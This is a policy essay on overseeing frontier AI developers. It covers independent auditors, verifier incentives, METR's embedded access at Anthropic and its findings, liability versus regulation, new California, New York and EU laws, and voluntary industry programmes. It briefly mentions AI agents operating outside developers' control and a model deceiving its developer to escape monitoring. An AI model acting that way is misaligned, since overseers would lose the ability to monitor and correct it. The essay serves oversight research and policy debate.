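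One remedy is to stop companies from choosing their auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For about half of the 473 factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

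This is unusually good evidence because the experiment compared similar factories under the two systems. But it changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve alone. A second team can also check a factory audit by measuring the same chimney with the same instrument, while AI evaluators have no equally reliable way to recheck whether a model hides its intentions. And so few AI evaluators are qualified that a random draw might keep selecting the same ones.

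### Paying verifiers to look for failures

A government could also change what it pays verifiers for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to show why paying a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch can fail. Developers learn which verifiers are thorough and behave well in front of them, so the thorough verifiers catch nobody and earn nothing. The paper recommends paying verifiers for every check unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught.

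Here is a simplified version with invented figures. A thorough inspection costs $4m more than a cursory one. A developer takes care if it expects a thorough inspection and cuts corners if it expects a cursory one. A cursory inspection has a 20% chance of catching a developer that cuts corners. The government later discovers every failure that a verifier misses.

| What the government pays | Thorough verifier earns | Cursory verifier earns |
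|---|---|---|
| $10m for each failure caught | −$4m | $2m |
| $10m unless the verifier missed a failure | $6m | $2m |

Under the bounty, cursory verifiers do better and thorough ones leave the market. Under the other rule, thorough verifiers do better, but only if the government is good at discovering what verifiers miss. If it discovers just half of the missed failures, a cursory verifier also earns $6m and has no reason to improve. The scheme therefore suits failures that become known later, such as a break-in to another company's systems, much better than a hidden flaw that causes no trouble for years. It also works less well if every developer is careful anyway, because a cursory verifier then has no failures to miss.

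### Making the auditor pay for mistakes

The law could let victims sue a verifier that negligently passed a dangerous company. This would make leniency riskier, but most evaluators are far too small to pay for a serious accident. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71m in six months, which is less than 1% of the cost of the $10bn accident in the example. An organisation that could lose everything over one mistake might also refuse to inspect the most dangerous models, or qualify its reports so heavily that nobody could use them.

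Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance would have insurers do the checking instead of private verifiers. Supporters of private verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil points out that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when electrical equipment burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but he thinks this still works because a product's customers are usually the people it could injure. People other than the customers bear much of the risk from frontier AI, so customers would put less pressure on an AI verifier to be strict.

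He concedes that insurers would have little reason to assess the worst catastrophes accurately, since they could not pay for the damage either. For such risks, he wants the government to keep some oversight, and insurers to disclose their assessments and face liability for false ones.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to make outside audits routine. AVERI works on standards for audits but doesn't conduct them. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors spend a limited time on a particular system, much as outside testers already do. At the highest, they monitor a company continuously and can detect attempts to deceive them. Audits at that level might give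 rival countries enough confidence to sign a treaty.

The levels would help insurers and customers judge how far to trust a clean report. But they measure how confident an auditor can be in its findings, so an audit at the highest level could still find that a company is dangerous.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to use outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has published the most detail about how it is doing so. In his September essay, Amodei gave embedded evaluators three tasks: to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess the company's training process as well as its finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

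On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied six METR employees with equipment and a place to work. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian-language report for InternetUA, describes the terms:

- METR can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
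- METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them.
- Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture.
- METR can state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the hidden information.

These terms are much better than the older ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic required no redactions.

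METR can warn the public but still cannot stop a release, which remains Anthropic's decision. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Amodei's comparison to bank supervision makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would come closer to bank supervision by placing government evaluators inside AI companies.

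Gyges also argues that METR is too small and too close to the people it assesses. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, so it avoids the rating agencies' main conflict of interest, but it still needs Anthropic's goodwill to keep its access.

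Each additional organisation with deep access is also another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed METR's systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### What the evaluators found

METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in public. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

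With more access, METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it believed internally. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but readers would have learned more from "roughly two".

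METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but adds that the models may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Safety frameworks need outsiders to make findings like this, since a company has a motive to decide that it has not reached a threshold.

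METR published that review on November 5, together with the longer study behind its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the study for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if progress had really sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It got a factor of only 1.4 when it applied the main benchmark to models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

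METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, whereas in October it described only narrow categories. This may be because the work began in August, before the October announcement.

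Anthropic has a serious reason for withholding the evidence. In a race, evidence about how to speed up research could help rivals speed up theirs, which would make everyone less safe. But an insurer or customer who reads the study then has to trust METR's judgment, and other researchers cannot use the evidence to develop better standards. Cotra had warned in September that nobody could develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgments.

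Earlier in the year, METR had shown that fuller disclosure is sometimes possible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would begin to operate outside their developers' control. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the four companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The companies may have found disclosure easier because evidence about safeguards reveals less to competitors than evidence about how to build better models.

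A government could read the parts of a study that are redacted for the public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts the redactions as necessary to get the study at all, but endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then see the full study without Anthropic's permission. They could also demand the same kind of evidence from a developer that had never let an evaluator in.

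## Do private incentives support government rules or replace them?

If Congress subpoenaed METR's full study, it would make a private audit more useful. But private and public measures can also weaken each other. A voluntary programme may persuade lawmakers that they don't need to act, and a company may do less safety work if it expects a rule to make someone else do it.

### Two accidents and four tests

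Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability after an accident with regulation before it, and gave four tests for choosing between them:

1. Who knows more about the danger and the price of reducing it? If the company does, liability lets it choose the best precaution.
2. Could the company pay for all the harm?
3. Would anyone sue it?
4. What would each system cost to run? Courts deal only with accidents that have happened, whereas a regulator has to check careful companies as well as careless ones.

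The table applies these tests to a chatbot that encourages one user to harm himself, and to a model that helps a terrorist kill thousands of people.

| Test | Chatbot harms one user | Model helps kill thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The developer has the conversations and can test changes. Favours lawsuits | The developer knows the model, but governments know more about weapons and attackers. Unclear |
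| Ability to pay | A large developer can pay. Favours lawsuits | No developer may be able to pay. Favours rules |
| Chance of a suit | The family often has a record of the chats. Favours lawsuits | Nobody may learn which model the attacker used. Favours rules |
| Running costs | Officials could not review billions of chats. Favours lawsuits | Officials would have only a few developers to inspect. Favours rules |

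A developer with $5bn to lose could pay the chatbot user's family $20m in full. If the attack did $100bn of harm, the same developer could pay only 5% of it.

For chatbots, the answer depends on whether people can see the harm. If a chatbot made a million users slightly lonelier, few would realise it was the cause and fewer would sue, so the third test would favour a rule. For the terrorist attack, the knowledge test is the weakest part of the case for rules, because officials who don't understand a model may require the wrong precaution. Officials can reduce that risk by making developers share what they know.

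Shavell concluded that liability should mainly control ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. His companion paper, Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators know too little about each company's risk, and companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. A rule can make every company take basic precautions, even companies that could never pay for an accident, and the threat of lawsuits gives richer companies a reason to look for further precautions.

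### What the new laws require

By December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had passed laws that cover frontier developers. The table lists the main duties of the largest developers under these laws.

| Law | Main duties | When it applies | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Since January 1, 2026 | $1m per violation |
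| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Test models, assess and reduce the most serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

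Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into compliance. The European law also requires developers to tell businesses that build on their models what those models can and can't do, which helps the businesses choose a supplier.

The two American laws mainly require disclosure and do not set a level of danger at which a developer must stop. The disclosures can make private pressure more effective. An insurer can read a developer's framework and make compliance with it a condition of cover. A customer can compare two developers' reports before signing a contract. Someone injured by a model can look for a precaution that the developer promised but failed to take.

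Breaking a rule can also cost a developer much more than the fine, because the breach can be used against it in court. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat a breach of a safety law as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If such evidence raised the share of harm that courts made a developer pay for from 20% to 70%, that would be enough to make both companies in the earlier two-company example careful. But a victim would still have to prove that the breach caused the injury, which is difficult if the developer's only offence was to publish a report late.

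SB 53 gives outsiders only limited information. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Incident reports go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public records requests, so an insurer or a victim cannot get them that way. The office will publish only anonymised summaries. The law also defines a critical incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without hurting anyone. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, because it injured nobody.

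California's SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives legal force to a private promise but also gives the developer a reason to promise less. A developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. If the law had required Anthropic to keep its 2023 promise to pause, the company could still have withdrawn the promise, as long as it did so openly.

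### Protecting people who speak up and companies that take care

California's SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal officials or a manager with authority over them. A developer may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. The law does not protect leaks to journalists, who have exposed some of the industry's worst practices.

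Suppose a researcher believes there is a 50% chance that reporting a danger would cost her $3m in shares. Her expected loss is $1.5m. If the law let her recover the money four times out of five, her expected loss would fall to $300,000. That is still a lot for one person, but more people would be willing to report.

A minimum standard can protect careful companies in a similar way. Hadfield and Freedman point out that voluntary standards bind only the companies that accept them, while a government can stop a less careful company from undercutting a careful one. If the law required the safety measure in the two-company example, an expected fine of more than $40m would remove the advantage of rushing.

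Under the EU's maximum, a company with $20bn of revenue could owe $600m, so a 7% chance of paying it would be enough to justify the measure. California does not require the measure, and its $1m penalty would be too small even if it did. The European law comes closer to a minimum standard, but it describes many duties in general terms, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether "reducing" a risk included an extra month of testing.

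Companies that meet a minimum standard can still lose in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that judges usually consider compliance with safety rules necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, so the threat of a lawsuit can push a company beyond the legal minimum. Lawmakers can remove that pressure by protecting compliant companies from lawsuits.

In a model by the economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer, courts and regulators both make mistakes, and a company may abandon a valuable product for fear of a mistaken verdict. Letting regulation replace lawsuits can then help society if the product's benefits outweigh the harm from too little care. This argument is reasonable for a medical chatbot whose benefits are large and whose errors officials can measure. It is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because nobody yet knows how to certify that a powerful model is safe.

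### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

Lawmakers may also decide that they need no rule because an industry already has its own programme. American chemical companies started theirs, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry was also falling, from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

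In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied whether the programme made its members pollute less. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own pollution targets and graded its own progress, and nobody outside had to check the grades. A board member of the trade association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

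The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox added up each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones. They then compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of the same size in the same line of business.

Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than similar companies that did not, and they improved more slowly after the programme began. When the researchers used a stricter method that compared each company with itself over time, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That estimate relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

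The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept improving at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that critics may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme. Members may also have reported their pollution more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

Membership could protect a careless company by making it harder to tell apart from good ones and by letting it argue in court, after an accident, that it had followed common practice. A voluntary standard can therefore weaken the threat of lawsuits as well as the demand for new laws. The association also had limited power to punish members, partly because antitrust law often restricts penalties that competitors impose on one another.

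In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance. The nuclear industry's inspection institute carried out real inspections and had a regulator behind it. The White House accord provides for outside auditors, but its success may depend on whether companies believe Congress will act if they break it.

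King and Lenox could measure the programme's effect only because federal law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. AI has no comparable public record. To test whether the accord works, researchers would need the same incident figures from companies that signed it and companies that did not, collected before and after September 2026. California's confidential reports might supply some of those figures if the state let researchers study them.

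### Do voluntary steps reduce support for laws?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies can use modest voluntary measures to prevent stricter laws. They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental rules. In all three groups, learning about fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes reduced support for stricter government rules.

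The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. An earlier version of the paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined. This makes sense because a voluntary programme does little about companies that refuse to join, while a law would bind them too.

Companies might volunteer solely to avoid regulation. One of the researchers told Stanford GSB (2019) that businesses may try to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are solving a problem themselves, which makes burdensome regulation look unnecessary. This need not be bad for society if the voluntary programme prevents the harm at a lower cost than regulation would. But Responsible Care shows that such a programme can also reassure people without preventing the harm.

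These experiments were about the environment, and people may think differently about AI. They also measured what people said they wanted, and an official who likes a voluntary programme in a survey might still vote for a law after an accident. But the White House accord resembles the programmes that had the largest effect, because most of the leading American developers signed it.

Public demand for AI rules was already high. Hadfield and Freedman cite a Quinnipiac survey of more than 1,500 American adults in which nearly 70% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. A pollster could measure the accord's effect on this demand by describing it to a random half of respondents in a new survey before asking everyone the same question. If support for regulation were much lower in that half, the accord would be weakening the demand for laws, even if its signatories did not intend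 it to.

Even a temporary loss of support matters, because it can delay a law. In the economic model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Suppose a law would prevent $70m of harm a year, net of compliance costs. If a voluntary programme delayed the law by two years, prevented no harm itself and saved $10m in administration, society would be $130m worse off.

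### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

A law can also weaken private incentives directly. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example to answer medical questions. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

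In the simplest version, with the revenue split equally, their profits are

**developer's profit = ½y − x²**

**specialist's profit = ½y − (y − x)²**

where x is the safety level the developer reaches and y is the level of the finished product. The squared terms mean that each extra step in safety costs more than the last. The developer moves first, so it can predict how the specialist will respond.

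Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to safety whatever level it starts from. If the developer contributed less, the finished product would be less safe and sell for less, so the developer also contributes 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. The next table shows what happens when the law sets a minimum.

| Minimum set by law | Developer reaches | Finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
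|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When the law binds only the specialist, the developer can stop spending on safety altogether, because it knows that the specialist must make up the difference and will do so as long as it still earns something. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no rule. In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, the companies also renegotiate how to split the revenue. A minimum of 0.49 then nearly doubles the developer's profit and leaves the specialist with none.

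The result depends on how the specialist would behave without the law. In this model, it always adds the same amount of safety, so the product is less safe if the developer cuts back. Tsoy's business customers improve a weak AI model until it reaches the level they want, so a minimum below that level has no effect and the rule does not backfire. A hospital that insists on a certain accuracy before it uses any chatbot behaves more like Tsoy's customers, while a start-up with a fixed safety budget is closer to the specialist.

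Laufer and colleagues also solved almost 50,000 versions of the model in which the companies choose performance as well as safety, and weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist could still backfire. The practical lesson is to put duties on both companies. In the last row of the table, both earn more than they would without a rule. Each would like to promise more safety work if the other did the same, but without a law the specialist would break its promise once the developer had done its part. This may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. The model leaves out harm to people who never buy the product, so a rule that is good for both companies could still be too weak for everyone else.

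### Accords and lawsuits, or statutes?

In 2026 the Trump administration preferred a voluntary accord and existing liability law to new federal statutes, and there is a serious case for this choice. Six companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Congress rarely passes a law that fast. New technology may also make a detailed statute outdated before Congress can amend it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts can judge each accident on its facts, and that an industry may find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single agency.

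The accord and the lawsuits could also reinforce each other. If a company that signed the accord skipped its outside audit and one of its models then injured someone, the victim's lawyers could cite the missing audit as evidence of negligence. The company might therefore get the audit it promised, even though the government could not fine it for skipping one.

This works best for accidents like the chatbot's and much less well for a mass-casualty attack. A developer that never signed the accord could also ignore it, though a court might still compare its conduct with that of companies that signed.

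Supporters of statutes add that the public should decide which risks to accept. Supporters of the accord can reply that elected officials negotiated it. However, nobody can vote against a company that later interprets it loosely. Hadfield and Freedman also argue that an auditor's findings have no consequences unless the law provides some.

A federal law could require a few basic precautions against the worst dangers and leave ordinary injuries to the courts, since the case for statutes is stronger for catastrophes and the case for lawsuits is stronger for most harm to individual users. Hadfield and Freedman point out that a private association writes America's fire codes, which have legal force because state fire marshals adopt them. Congress could likewise give legal force to the accord's four layers of control by requiring every frontier developer to comply and penalizing those that don't.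 If lawmakers instead cite the accord as a reason to wait, it will have taken the place of government rules it could have helped them write.
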